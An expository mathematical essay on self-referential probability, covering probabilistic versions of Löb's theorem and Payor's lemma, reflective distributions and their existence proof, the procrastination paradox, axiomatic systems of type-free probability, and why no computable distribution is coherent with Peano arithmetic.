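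Slack removes the contradiction by letting P(L) be exactly 0.9. The reasoner is then certain that P(L) ≥ 0.89, that P(L) ≥ 0.8999 and so on, but assigns probability only 0.1 to P(L) ≥ 0.9. No other value is possible for a reasoner that obeys the principles. If P(L) were 0.93, the reasoner would be certain that P(L) ≥ 0.92 and hence certain of ¬L. If P(L) were 0.87, then P(¬L) would be 0.13, so the reasoner would be certain that P(¬L) ≥ 0.12, hence that P(L) ≤ 0.88, and hence certain of L.

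### Is there another reason for the slack?

One of Armstrong's readers asked whether the slack has any intuitive justification beyond blocking the proof of Löb's theorem. The only reply came from another reader, who could not see one.

Approximation seems to provide at least part of a reason for slack that doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. Suppose a reasoner can find out its own probability for A to any finite number of decimal places, but never exactly. If P(A) is exactly 0.9, it can't determine from any finite number of places whether the value is 0.9 or slightly less, but two or three places are enough to confirm that P(A) is above 0.89. The reasoner therefore needs slack to get from "P(A) is at least 0.9" to a confident belief about P(A). This also fits Armstrong's description of the probabilities inside the system as arbitrarily close approximations to the real ones.

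But this justification does not go far enough. If P(A) is strictly greater than 0.9, a good enough approximation will confirm exactly that, with no loss. One might therefore expect T to prove a strict rule without slack:

T ⊢ P(A) > 1 − a → □_c(P(A) > 1 − a).

The argument of the last section also rules this out. Let L be equivalent to "P(L) ≤ 0.9". If P(L) were above 0.9, the strict rule would make the reasoner nearly certain of ¬L. T therefore proves P(L) ≤ 0.9, which gives L and then P(L) ≥ 0.99, a contradiction. This argument does not rule out a reasoner that obeys the strict rule, only one that is certain it does, and the idea of limited decimal places does not explain why.

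The strict rule gives another reason to state the principles separately for each value of the slack. Suppose T proved the second principle as a single statement about all positive values of the slack, along with equally general versions of the other two. T could then prove the strict rule, because whenever P(A) > 1 − a, some positive slack is smaller than the margin by which P(A) exceeds 1 − a.

### What provable trust still implies

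For the contradiction F, T proves □_b F → F only because it proves that □_b F is false. This is a special case, so it does not show that uncertain reasoners can trust themselves freely.

Suppose that a sentence Q has P(Q) = 0.95 and that T proves "if P(Q) ≥ 0.9, then Q". The second principle makes the reasoner nearly certain that P(Q) ≥ 0.94, and therefore that P(Q) ≥ 0.9. The first makes it nearly certain of the implication, and the third makes it nearly certain of Q. Since all the errors can be made arbitrarily small, P(Q) must be 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is 0.95. Provable trust at the level 0.9 thus rules out every probability strictly between 0.9 and 1. This result resembles Löb's theorem, except that it also assumes high confidence in Q and concludes that Q has probability 1 rather than that T proves Q.

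This seems right, because someone who gives many claims a probability of 0.95 should expect about one in twenty of them to be false, and so should not accept that whatever they are 90% sure of is true. However, trusting one's opinion of a claim no longer requires believing the claim. *Comparing Payor & Löb* points out that someone who considers a claim x very unlikely can think their opinion of x is very probably accurate without thinking that x is true.

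The same reasoning applies to the probabilistic version of Henkin's sentence, often called a truth-teller. qmaurmann (2014), a blogger, looked for a probabilistic Löb's theorem to analyse such sentences. Let H be equivalent to "P(H) ≥ 0.9". T proves □_0.1 H → H, so P(H) is either 1 or at most 0.9. If P(H) is below 0.9, the reasoner is certain of this and therefore of ¬H, so P(H) is 0. This leaves 0, 0.9 and 1 as candidates, and the principles do not determine which is correct, although Löb's theorem does settle Henkin's original sentence.

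### Proofs of bounded length

Unlike slack in a probability, a limit on proof length does not defeat Löb's theorem. Write □[k]A for "A has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Critch proves that if T proves that □[k]p(k) → p(k) for all k, then T proves p(k) for all k above some threshold. (Critch allows other length limits besides k, as long as they grow fast enough.) The counterpart of the second principle is that if A has a proof of at most k characters, then some longer proof, of at most E(k) characters, shows that it has one. The inner limit k does not change, because one can count the characters of a proof exactly, so only the outer proof gets longer. The argument applies this rule only to proofs much shorter than k, so the extra length still fits when k is large. Critch's main example is a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in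 which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The program reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent will cooperate. Two copies of the program cooperate when k is large, because if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, both copies find it and cooperate, so the theorem applies. The copies might seem bound to wait for each other until the search runs out, and Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all answered wrongly at first. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked a bounded Löb theorem in Lean 4, a program that verifies formal proofs. Earlier work had assumed that E(k) grows only in proportion to k. For their own proof system, they proved a much weaker but sufficient bound, a polynomial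 of degree 16. This step took up about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines.

### Payor's lemma

Another way around the difficulty is to use a theorem that does not need the second principle. One is Payor's lemma, the original of the probabilistic lemma proved earlier by monotonicity:

If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

As before, trust is belief in □x → x, the claim that belief in x is reliable. Löb's theorem assumes that belief in x makes x true, whereas Payor's lemma assumes that trust makes x true. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* gives the example of a group of people, where x is the statement that everyone in the group cooperates. Payor's lemma then assumes that everyone will cooperate if the group has verified that it is trustworthy, meaning that it would cooperate if it verified that it would.

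The six steps given earlier for □_a also prove this version, because provability satisfies the first principle and monotonicity. None of the steps contains a self-referential sentence or needs to apply □ to □x on its own.

Armstrong's contradiction F does not undermine the probabilistic version. T proves □_b F → F, so by the first principle it also proves □_b(□_b F → F). To satisfy Payor's assumption, T would also have to prove that □_b(□_b F → F) implies F. T would then prove F itself, so a consistent T cannot satisfy the assumption.

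If we have only the first and third principles instead of exact monotonicity, the proof loses a small amount e, and T ⊢ □_a x → □_(a+e)(□_a x → x) is the best we can get. A slightly stronger assumption makes up for the loss:

If T ⊢ □_(a+e)(□_a x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

If a = 0.10 and e = 0.01, x has to follow from 89% confidence in the reliability claim instead of 90%. The analogue of Löb's theorem still fails under any such adjustment, because F is a counterexample at every threshold.

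The lemma assumes that trust in x makes x true, which is more demanding than assuming that belief in x does. For provability, the two assumptions are equivalent. PA proves a version of Löb's theorem that makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so trust and belief coincide. For probabilities, belief in x still implies trust in x, but trust can be present without belief, as in the case of F. There is no reason why anyone's trust should make an ordinary mathematical claim true, such as one about prime numbers, so the lemma is of little use for such claims. It applies mainly to claims about what the reasoners themselves will do.

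Kumar uses it this way for a group whose members have different thresholds. The group is reliable if 90% confidence that everyone cooperates implies that everyone does. Suppose three members each cooperate if their confidence in the group's reliability reaches 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If confidence in its reliability reaches 0.9, all three thresholds are met, so everyone cooperates. This implication is Payor's assumption with a = 0.1, so the lemma gives T ⊢ x.

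A comment on Kumar's post extends the result to members who are not fully dependable. If trust guarantees only that each of the three cooperates with probability at least 0.7, their probabilities of not cooperating add up to at most 0.9, so all three cooperate with probability at least 0.1. When x is the statement "the probability that everyone cooperates is at least 0.1", the lemma shows that T proves x. The discussion notes that this conclusion is weaker than the original. T proves only a lower bound on the probability that everyone cooperates, so the group may still be unlikely to cooperate.

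Kumar's own version has a similar weakness. He reads ⊢ as "has probability one", so he concludes only that the reasoner is certain of x, and Demski's counterexample showed that such certainty can be mistaken. To conclude that the members will cooperate, one needs T ⊢ x to mean that T proves x, and T's theorems must be true.

The lemma also needs a consistent theory. Demski notes that its two rules, certainty of theorems and monotonicity, are trivially consistent because one can give every sentence probability one. He then asks whether all four of his laws of probability are consistent together.

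These laws are consistent on their own. Take the natural numbers and let the symbol P stand for some coherent distribution. Every sentence is either true or false in this structure, and assigning probability 1 to the true ones and 0 to the false ones gives another coherent distribution. Let P stand for this new distribution in a second structure, and continue in the same way. Any proof uses the rules about theorems only finitely many times, and each use rules out at most one more structure at the start of the sequence, so every theorem is true in all the structures from some point on. The sentence 0 = 1 is false in every structure, so it is not a theorem. But in each later structure, P stands for the truth values of the previous structure and not for its own, so the construction does not show whether a reasoner can follow these laws and also know its own probabilities.

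## What a coherent distribution can know about its own probabilities

If T has no axioms about the symbol P, a coherent distribution can be badly wrong about itself. It can assign probability 1 to the sentence "P(A) < 0.3" and still assign probability 0.7 to A. To know its own probabilities, the distribution must be certain of claims about P that are true of the distribution itself.

### Why exact self-knowledge is inconsistent

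The strictest version of this requirement covers every comparison with a rational number r:

if P(A) < r, then P(P(A) < r) = 1, and
if P(A) ≥ r, then P(P(A) ≥ r) = 1.

From here on, let G be a sentence that means "my probability is below 1/2" instead of Gödel's sentence. The diagonal lemma supplies it:

T ⊢ G ↔ P(G) < 1/2.

Suppose P(G) < 1/2. By the first line, the distribution assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) < 1/2, and therefore to G, which contradicts the assumption. Suppose instead that P(G) ≥ 1/2. By the second line, the distribution assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) ≥ 1/2, and therefore to ¬G, so P(G) = 0, which is also a contradiction. No coherent distribution, therefore, knows its own probabilities exactly.

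The argument needs a language that can form G. Economists often use Harsanyi models to study players who have beliefs about beliefs. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2024) cites a logic for these models in which "the probability that …" is an operator that, like "not", applies to a sentence rather than to its code. The diagonal lemma therefore can't produce G in that logic. But if a reasoner can do arithmetic and has a predicate for its own probabilities, its language must contain G.

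Truth has the same problem. Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that a consistent theory like PA cannot contain a predicate True for which it proves True(A) ↔ A for every sentence A, because the diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to its own untruth. One standard response is to discuss the truth of a language only in a richer language. Another is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. In March 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a third proposal, which was to replace truth with probability. An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) gives their complaint about the second response: nothing limits how many sentences end up without a truth value, and many of these are sentences of real interest. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the workshop where they developed the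 idea.)

### The reflection principle

Christiano and his co-authors require self-knowledge only for strict inequalities. Their reflection principle is the following, for every sentence A of the language with the symbol P and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(A) < b) = 1.

We call a distribution that satisfies this principle reflective. The numbers a and b may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, so if P(A) = 1, a reflective distribution assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(A) > 0.999. The principle settles how P(A) compares with every rational number except one equal to P(A). If P(A) = 0.7, the distribution assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(A) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, but it may assign a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to the statement that P(A) is below 0.7.

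G now has exactly one consistent probability, 1/2. As with the earlier sentence that meant "my probability is below 0.9", the consistent value is the threshold, because a lower value would force the probability of G to be 1 and a higher value would force it to be 0. Since G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2", the distribution also assigns that claim probability 1/2, even though it assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.499999 and 0.500001.

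Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) illustrates the result with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The reasoner answers that its probability is almost exactly 30%, with a 30% chance of being slightly under and a 70% chance of being slightly over. (Strictly, the 70% also has to cover being exactly 30%.)

This is possible because a coherent distribution is a probability measure over models, and models can contain numbers that are not ordinary real numbers. The reflective distribution assigns probability 1 to P(G) > 1/2 − 1/n for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, so a randomly drawn model satisfies all of these inequalities with probability 1. In half of the models, P(G) is still below 1/2. No ordinary number below 1/2 satisfies all of the inequalities, so in these models P(G) must be below 1/2 by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than every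 ordinary positive fraction. The general claim "for every positive e, P(G) > 1/2 − e" is equivalent to P(G) ≥ 1/2, so it has probability only 1/2, even though each instance with an ordinary positive fraction e has probability 1.

Reflection also has a converse. If a distribution gives any positive probability to the claim that P(A) lies between a and b, endpoints included, then the claim is true. Otherwise P(A) would be below a or above b, and by reflection the distribution would assign probability 1 to that, leaving none for the claim. The converse fails for strict inequalities. The sentence L in Demski's objection, which T proves equivalent to "P(L) < 1", has probability exactly 1, so a reflective distribution also assigns probability 1 to the false statement that P(L) is less than 1. Such errors occur only where the true value is the endpoint. A coauthor of *Reflection in Probabilistic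 Logic*, replying to a reader, considered this a minor drawback and compared it to programming, where nobody relies on exact comparisons of decimal fractions.

Because P(G) = 1/2, a distribution that gives every sentence probability 0 or 1 cannot satisfy reflection over the full language. If reflection applied only to sentences without the symbol P, such a distribution could describe itself correctly on that part of the language. The first draft mistakenly stated the main theorem for just those sentences. A reader pointed out that this made the theorem trivial, and was told that the proof covered the full language.

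### Why a reflective distribution exists

The existence proof has to show that all sentences can have consistent probabilities together, not only that G can have one. It treats a distribution as a point with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for each sentence. Let K be the set of all such points that are coherent with T. K is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in K is also in K. It is also compact, which here means that every sequence of distributions in K has a subsequence that converges, sentence by sentence, to a member of K.

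For each distribution Q in K, let f(Q) be the set of all distributions in K that assign probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(A) < b" whenever a < Q(A) < b. If the symbol P stands for Q, these sentences are the true strict bounds on Q's values. A distribution is reflective if it assigns probability 1 to every true strict bound on its own values, so the task is to find a Q that belongs to f(Q).

A version of Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem for infinitely many coordinates guarantees such a Q if f meets three conditions. First, f(Q) must never be empty. We can construct a member by taking a model of T, interpreting the symbol P as Q, and giving probability 1 to every sentence true in the resulting model and 0 to the rest. Second, f(Q) must be convex. It is, because a weighted average of two distributions that give a sentence probability 1 also gives it probability 1.

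The third condition is that f has a closed graph, which means that if Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, R₁, R₂, … converge to R, and each Rₙ belongs to f(Qₙ), then R belongs to f(Q). If a < Q(A) < b, then a < Qₙ(A) < b for all large n, since Qₙ(A) converges to Q(A). Each of these Rₙ therefore assigns probability 1 to a < P(A) < b, and so does their limit R. This step would fail with "≤" in place of "<", because Q(A) could equal b while every Qₙ(A) was slightly above b, and then no Rₙ would have to assign probability 1 to P(A) ≤ b.

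G illustrates the theorem. Every distribution in f(Q) gives G probability 1 if Q(G) is below 1/2 and probability 0 if Q(G) is above 1/2. When Q(G) is 1/2, the list contains only bounds on either side of 1/2, so f(Q) includes distributions that give G every probability from 0 to 1. The graph therefore has a vertical line at 1/2, which crosses the diagonal, where input and output agree. An ordinary function that jumped from 1 to 0 could miss the diagonal.

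### Checking the three principles

The comments on Armstrong's post left open whether reflective distributions satisfy his derivation principles. They do if ⊢ means "has probability one" and we allow some slack in the third principle. They don't if ⊢ means that T proves the sentence, because T has no axioms about P. The following derivation treats each instance separately, for positive rational numbers a, b, c and e.

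The first principle holds for the reason given in discussing Kumar's argument: if P(A) = 1, the distribution is certain that P(A) > 1 − a.

The second principle is □_a A → □_c □_(a+b) A. There are two cases, depending on the actual value of P(A):

1. If P(A) > 1 − a − b, reflection makes the distribution certain of □_(a+b) A. By the first principle, it is then certain of □_c □_(a+b) A, so it is certain of the whole implication.
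2. If P(A) ≤ 1 − a − b, then P(A) is strictly below 1 − a. Reflection makes the distribution certain that □_a A is false, so again it is certain of the implication.

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.01, the first case covers every value above 0.89 and the second covers the rest. The slack b puts a tie at 0.90 in the first case and a tie at 0.89 in the second, so reflection can handle both.

For the third principle, with slack, the sentence is □_a(A → B) → (□_b A → □_(a+b+e) B). If P(B) > 1 − a − b − e, the distribution is certain of the last part and therefore of the whole. Otherwise P(B) ≤ 1 − a − b − e, and the modus ponens bound, P(B) ≥ P(A) + P(A → B) − 1, gives

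P(A) + P(A → B) ≤ 2 − a − b − e.

Then P(A → B) is below 1 − a or P(A) is below 1 − b, since otherwise their sum would be at least 2 − a − b. By reflection, the distribution assigns probability 1 to whichever inequality holds. It therefore assigns probability 1 to one of the premises being false, and so again to the implication.

Without slack, the second principle fails. Let A be G, a = 1/2, b = 0 and c = 0.1, which gives

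□_(1/2) G → □_0.1 □_(1/2) G.

The premise is "P(G) ≥ 1/2", which is equivalent to ¬G and has probability 1/2. The conclusion is that this premise has probability at least 0.9. That is false, so by reflection the distribution assigns it probability 0. The implication is then true exactly when the premise is false, so it has probability 1/2. The same calculation works for any c below 1/2.

A similar limit affects practical proposals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that estimates the probability of any true-or-false statement, including mathematical ones, and forecasts the effects of its own answers. If asked for the probability of a statement equivalent to "your answer will be below 1/2", the system cannot both answer coherently and know exactly what its answer is. At best, it can describe its own probabilities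 to within a margin.

### Certainty of one's own coherence

The slack e in the third principle has a different cause from the slack in the second. A reflective distribution satisfies the modus ponens bound but may not assign probability 1 to the statement that it does. In some of its models, the values of the symbol P can violate the bound by an infinitesimal, which matters only when P(A → B), P(A) and P(B) are exactly 1 − a, 1 − b and 1 − a − b. If the distribution assigns probability 1 to "P is coherent", these models have probability zero and the third principle holds without slack.

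The theorem of Christiano and his co-authors shows that a coherent reflective distribution exists, but not that one exists that is certain of its own coherence. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* states the stronger result without proof. When T is PA, a small change to the existence proof is enough to prove it. The modified proof replaces K with the set of distributions that are coherent with T and certain of the sentence C, "P is coherent with T". Convexity, compactness and the closed graph carry over.

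We still need to check that f(Q) is never empty. For any Q in the new set, we let the symbol P stand for Q in the ordinary natural numbers. The axioms of PA are true in this structure. So is C, because Q is coherent with T and "T proves" has its usual meaning in the ordinary numbers. The distribution that gives probability 1 to all truths of this structure therefore belongs to f(Q). The same construction, starting from any distribution coherent with T, gives a member of the new set, so that set is not empty either. By Kakutani's theorem, some distribution is coherent and reflective, and gives probability 1 to the statement that it is coherent with T.

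Repeating the change shows that Demski's four laws of probability are consistent with approximate self-knowledge, a question he left open in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom "P is coherent with Tₙ". If Q is coherent with Tₙ, the natural numbers with P standing for Q satisfy Tₙ₊₁, so by induction every Tₙ has distributions coherent with it. These sets of distributions are compact and each contains the next, so some distributions belong to all of them. Applying Kakutani's theorem to these shared distributions gives a reflective one. Let U be the union of the Tₙ. Any proof in U uses finitely many axioms, so if U proves A, then some Tₙ does, and Tₙ₊₁ proves P(A) = 1. The other three laws follow in the same way, so a reflective distribution can be certain of a theory that contains all four.

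The single axiom "P is coherent with this whole theory" cannot replace U's chain of axioms. With that axiom, the theory would prove that anything it proves has probability 1 and that 0 = 1 has probability 0. It would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. Cieśliński and colleagues prove a similar result for their axioms. According to them, Hannes Leitgeb's earlier systems stop at the first step and assert only that whatever the background theory proves without the principles about probability has probability 1.

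### Stating reflection inside the system

One might hope for a distribution that is reflective and also certain that it is. Let I be the reflection principle written as a single sentence of the language, with its quantifiers:

For all sentences A and all rationals a and b, if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(A) < b) = 1.

No reflective distribution can be certain of both C and I. If P(G) < 1/2, then I, applied to G with a = −1 and b = 1/2, implies that the claim "P(G) < 1/2" has probability 1. G is equivalent to that claim, so by C it also has probability 1, which contradicts P(G) < 1/2. A distribution certain of C and I would therefore be certain that P(G) ≥ 1/2, and hence certain of ¬G, so it would assign G probability 0. But reflection requires P(G) to be 1/2.

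The argument uses only one instance of I, so the quantifiers are not really the problem. Reflection concerns the actual value of P(G), which is exactly 1/2, but I also applies to models in which the value is less than 1/2 by an infinitesimal.

A reflective distribution also cannot give C and I a small positive probability. If it could, a reasoner could condition on them and gain more self-knowledge at each step. The same post announces this impossibility, which has a short proof. Let R be the conjunction of C and I, suppose P(R) > 0, and choose a positive rational p below P(R). The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H with T ⊢ H ↔ P(H ∧ R) < p.

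1. Assume R and P(H ∧ R) < p. By I, the claim P(H ∧ R) < p has probability 1, so by C the sentence H has probability 1, and P(H ∧ R) = P(R). Then P(R) < p.
2. Since p is actually below P(R), reflection makes the distribution certain that P(R) > p. It is therefore certain that R implies P(H ∧ R) ≥ p, which means that R implies ¬H.
3. Hence P(H ∧ R) = 0. By reflection, the distribution is certain that P(H ∧ R) < p, and so it is certain of H.
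4. But then P(H ∧ R) = P(R), which is positive, and this contradicts step 3.

A distribution can be certain of C and I if it is not itself reflective. We can construct one by interpreting the symbol P as a reflective distribution in the ordinary natural numbers, then giving probability 1 to every sentence that is true under this interpretation. These sentences include C and I. But the new distribution gives G probability 0 while being certain that G has probability 1/2, because its beliefs about probabilities accurately describe the reflective distribution rather than itself.

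Allowing a fixed margin of error e might avoid the problem. The weaker principle is that if a < P(A) < b, then with probability at least 1 − e, P(A) lies between a − e and b + e. A reflective distribution is certain of each instance, by the same division into cases as before. It is less clear whether it can be certain of the general statement, which covers all sentences at once. Readers of the post discussed an argument that it cannot when e is small. The argument uses a more elaborate self-referential sentence, and nobody there had checked the details.

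### The procrastination problem

Reflection gives a reasoner a kind of trust in its own later judgements, and this trust can be misplaced. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants someone to press a button but does not care when. At each moment it can press the button or leave the job to its later self. The agent reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a good argument that someone will press it later still. Either way someone presses it, so the agent does not need to press it now. Since the same reasoning applies at every moment, nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

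They report that the probabilistic system of Christiano and his co-authors has almost the same problem as systems based on proof. They refer for this to a technical report by Benya Fallenstein, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, also mentioned in MIRI's *New paper* (2014). One can derive a version of the problem directly from reflection. Number the moments 0, 1, 2, … and suppose the agent uses the same reflective distribution P throughout. At each moment it presses the button exactly when its probability that it will press later is below 0.99. Let Bₙ be the sentence "the agent presses at moment n" and Eₙ the sentence "the agent presses at moment n or later". The agent's rule is then

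T ⊢ Bₙ ↔ P(Eₙ₊₁) < 0.99.

Suppose P(Eₙ) is below 0.99 for some n. Eₙ₊₁ implies Eₙ, so P(Eₙ₊₁) is also below 0.99. By reflection, the distribution assigns probability 1 to this fact, and therefore to Bₙ and then to Eₙ, which contradicts the assumption. So P(Eₙ) is at least 0.99 for every n. The agent never presses the button, even though at every moment it is at least 99% confident that it will press it later.

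A coherent distribution can be confident of something false, so this isn't a contradiction. If the probabilities are above 0.99, reflection makes the distribution certain, for each ordinary number n, that the agent does not press at moment n, but at least 99% confident that it presses at some moment. In the models that give rise to this confidence, the agent presses at a moment whose number is larger than every ordinary number. The existence proof works for any consistent T, including the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, so a distribution can be wrong about the button even if it is right about every arithmetical question that doesn't use the symbol P.

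The same defect appears in infinite sequences of theories that extend PA, when each theory proves that the next one is sound, meaning that what it proves is true. Yudkowsky's write-up for a December 2013 workshop reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that no theory in such a sequence is true of the ordinary natural numbers. An agent whose theory cannot prove its own soundness does better with the button, because Löb's theorem, which prevents it from trusting its later self, also prevents the mistake in this case. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent that reasons in ordinary set theory cannot prove that its later self will take care of the matter, so it presses the button now.

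The example's importance is open to question because it requires an endless future and an agent that is completely indifferent to delay. The problem disappears if the agent knows which moment is the last. The agent is certain that it cannot press after that moment, so it presses then if it has not already, and it can safely rely on this at all earlier moments. Discounting, which gives less weight to later results, also gives the agent a reason not to delay indefinitely.

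Fallenstein and Soares use discounting in one of their partial solutions. They cite Fallenstein's result that an infinite sequence of true theories exists in which each theory proves the next one reliable about statements of the form "at every time, such and such holds", where a computation can check each time separately. "Nothing has gone wrong by time t, for any t" has this form, but "the agent presses the button at some time" does not, and trust in claims of the second kind leads to procrastination. With discounting, a comparison between two plans can take the first form, because one can bound how much everything after a given time matters. The difficulty therefore seems manageable for an agent that discounts, but reflection alone does not guarantee that confidence about the unlimited future is accurate.

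### Axioms and truth-value gaps

The reflection principle is a condition on one distribution, stated from outside. Logicians have also looked for axioms about type-free probability, which is probability that applies to sentences about probability itself. Cieśliński and colleagues propose a basic system, RKf, that consists of the usual finite laws of probability and the rule that if the system proves A, it also proves P(A) = 1. They then ask which principles of self-knowledge one can add as axioms. Their results concern certainty only, and a comparison with reflective distributions shows how much depends on the word "axiom":

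| Principle | Can one add it to RKf? | Is it true of every reflective distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| If P(A) = 1, then P(P(A) = 1) = 1 | No | No, it fails for L |
| If P(A) < 1, then P(P(A) < 1) = 1 | No | Yes |
| If P(P(A) < 1) = 1, then P(A) < 1 | No | No, it fails for L |
| If P(P(A) = 1) = 1, then P(A) = 1 | Yes | Yes |

The second row is a case of reflection. It is true of every reflective distribution, but adding it as an axiom makes RKf inconsistent, because the rule would then require certainty of the axiom itself. The fourth row also follows from reflection. If P(A) were below 1, the distribution would be certain of that, so it could not be certain that P(A) = 1.

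RKf also makes the mistake about L seem less of a flaw. Cieśliński and colleagues reject the principle that whatever has probability 1 is true. Together with the rule about theorems, that principle leads to a contradiction, the Kaplan–Montague paradox. So a reasoner that is certain of everything it proves cannot consistently assume that its certainties are always true. Cieśliński and colleagues add that the failure of these principles of self-knowledge agrees with the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who argues on different grounds that people cannot always know their own states of mind.

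A second system, RKσ, extends the laws to infinitely many cases by requiring the probability that some number has a property to equal the limit of the probabilities that one of the first n numbers has it. RKσ is consistent but ω-inconsistent, meaning it proves that some number has a certain property and also proves, for each particular number, that the number lacks it. The procrastinating agent's beliefs have the same pattern. In both cases the problem affects only sentences about probability, since RKσ is sound for purely mathematical sentences.

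Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* gives up some laws of probability instead. Following Saul Kripke's theory of truth, she allows problematic sentences to lack a truth value, and she expresses self-knowledge with a truth predicate: if it is true that A has a given probability, then it is certain that A has that probability. For a sentence like G, neither "P(G) ≥ 1/2" nor its negation needs to be true, so the principle doesn't require certainty about either. But "G or not G" may not have probability 1, and it is more natural to think of G as having a range of probabilities than a single number.

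The reflective distribution seems the best choice for the derivation principles, because the third principle depends on the ordinary laws of probability and the second needs only approximate self-knowledge. Campbell-Moore's approach keeps an exact principle of self-knowledge but loses those laws for the sentences that cause trouble. The axiomatic approach shows that a reasoner can prove rather little about its own probabilities.

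### Which reflective distribution?

Coherence and reflection leave a reasoner's probabilities largely undetermined. The truth-teller sentence, for example, still has its three candidate values, and the existence proof does not determine which one it takes.

Conditional probabilities are even less constrained. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gave this example. Let G′ be equivalent to "P(G′) < 0.1", so that P(G′) = 0.1. A person can take either $5 or a ticket that pays $10 if G′ is false, which is worth $9 on average. Suppose the person is certain to take the $5, so taking the ticket has probability zero. Reflection requires the person to be certain that this probability is below every positive fraction, but the symbol P may still give it an infinitesimal value. The probability of G′ given that the person takes the ticket is then a ratio of two infinitesimals, which reflection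 does not constrain. If that ratio is above one half, the ticket seems to be worth less than $5, and taking the $5 seems right. The person could therefore be coherent and satisfy reflection, yet predictably make the worse choice.

Kakutani's theorem shows that a reflective distribution exists but gives no procedure for calculating its values. Yudkowsky wrote when he announced the result that any application would first need a computable version. A better proof could not supply one for this definition, because a reflective distribution must be coherent with T, and no computable distribution is coherent with PA, whether or not it is reflective.

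## Why no computable distribution is coherent with arithmetic

A distribution P is computable if some program takes any sentence A and any margin of error e, always halts, and outputs a fraction within e of P(A). No computable distribution is coherent with PA. The proof needs a stronger fact about PA than that no program can decide which sentences it proves. A coherent distribution gives probability 1 to every sentence PA proves, but it may also give probability 1 to sentences that PA cannot prove, so knowing that P(A) = 1 does not establish whether A is a theorem.

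### Sorting theorems from refutable sentences

No program can halt on every sentence of arithmetic and output "yes" for every theorem of PA and "no" for every sentence that PA refutes. This is true even if the program may output either answer for undecidable sentences, which makes its task easier than deciding which sentences are theorems. Logicians call the theorems and the refutable sentences recursively inseparable ("recursive" is an older word for "computable").

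To see why, suppose M exists. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence Z such that

PA ⊢ Z ↔ "M outputs 'no' for Z".

Here M is a program that always halts, outputting "yes" for every sentence PA proves and "no" for every sentence PA refutes, and Z is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "M outputs 'no' for Z". If M outputs "no" for Z, PA can prove this by tracing M's run, so PA proves Z and M should have output "yes". If M outputs "yes" for Z, PA can prove that in the same way, so PA refutes Z and M should have output "no".

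A computable coherent distribution P would give us such an M. Given a sentence A, M estimates P(A) to within 1/4 and outputs "yes" if the estimate is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. Theorems have probability 1 and refutable sentences have probability 0, so the estimate is at least 3/4 for any theorem and at most 1/4 for any refutable sentence. M would therefore separate every theorem from every refutable sentence, which is impossible.

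Z resembles the sentence G, "my probability is below 1/2", but G can be true in some models of PA and false in others because PA has no axioms about the symbol P. Z has the same truth value in every model because it is about the output of a particular program, which can be checked step by step in PA.

The impossibility remains even if theorems need only have probability at least 0.9 and refutable sentences at most 0.1. If a computable assignment met these bounds, estimating its values to within 0.1 would be enough to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do. This rules out any such computable assignment of numbers, whether or not it obeys the laws of probability.

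In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove non-computability in a different way. Given a computable coherent P, a program can go through all sentences in order, estimating how probable each sentence and its negation are together with the sentences already accepted. It accepts whichever of the two it first confirms to have positive probability. At least one always does, so a close enough estimate will confirm it. The accepted sentences form a complete consistent extension of PA that a program can list. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every consistent extension of PA that a program can list leaves some sentence undecided, so no such P exists.

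No program can compute lower bounds that converge to the values of a distribution P that is coherent with arithmetic. Since P(A) = 1 − P(¬A), a lower bound on P(¬A) gives an upper bound on P(A). Running such a program on both sentences would therefore give upper and lower bounds on P(A) that get arbitrarily close. This would make P computable, but no coherent distribution is computable.

### Approximable and definable distributions

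A distribution P can meet two requirements that are weaker than computability. P is approximable in the limit if a program can produce, for each sentence A, an endless sequence of guesses that converges to P(A). The program need not indicate how close its guesses are. P is arithmetically definable if some formula of arithmetic holds of A's code and a rational number q exactly when q is less than P(A). Every computable distribution is approximable, and every approximable one is definable.

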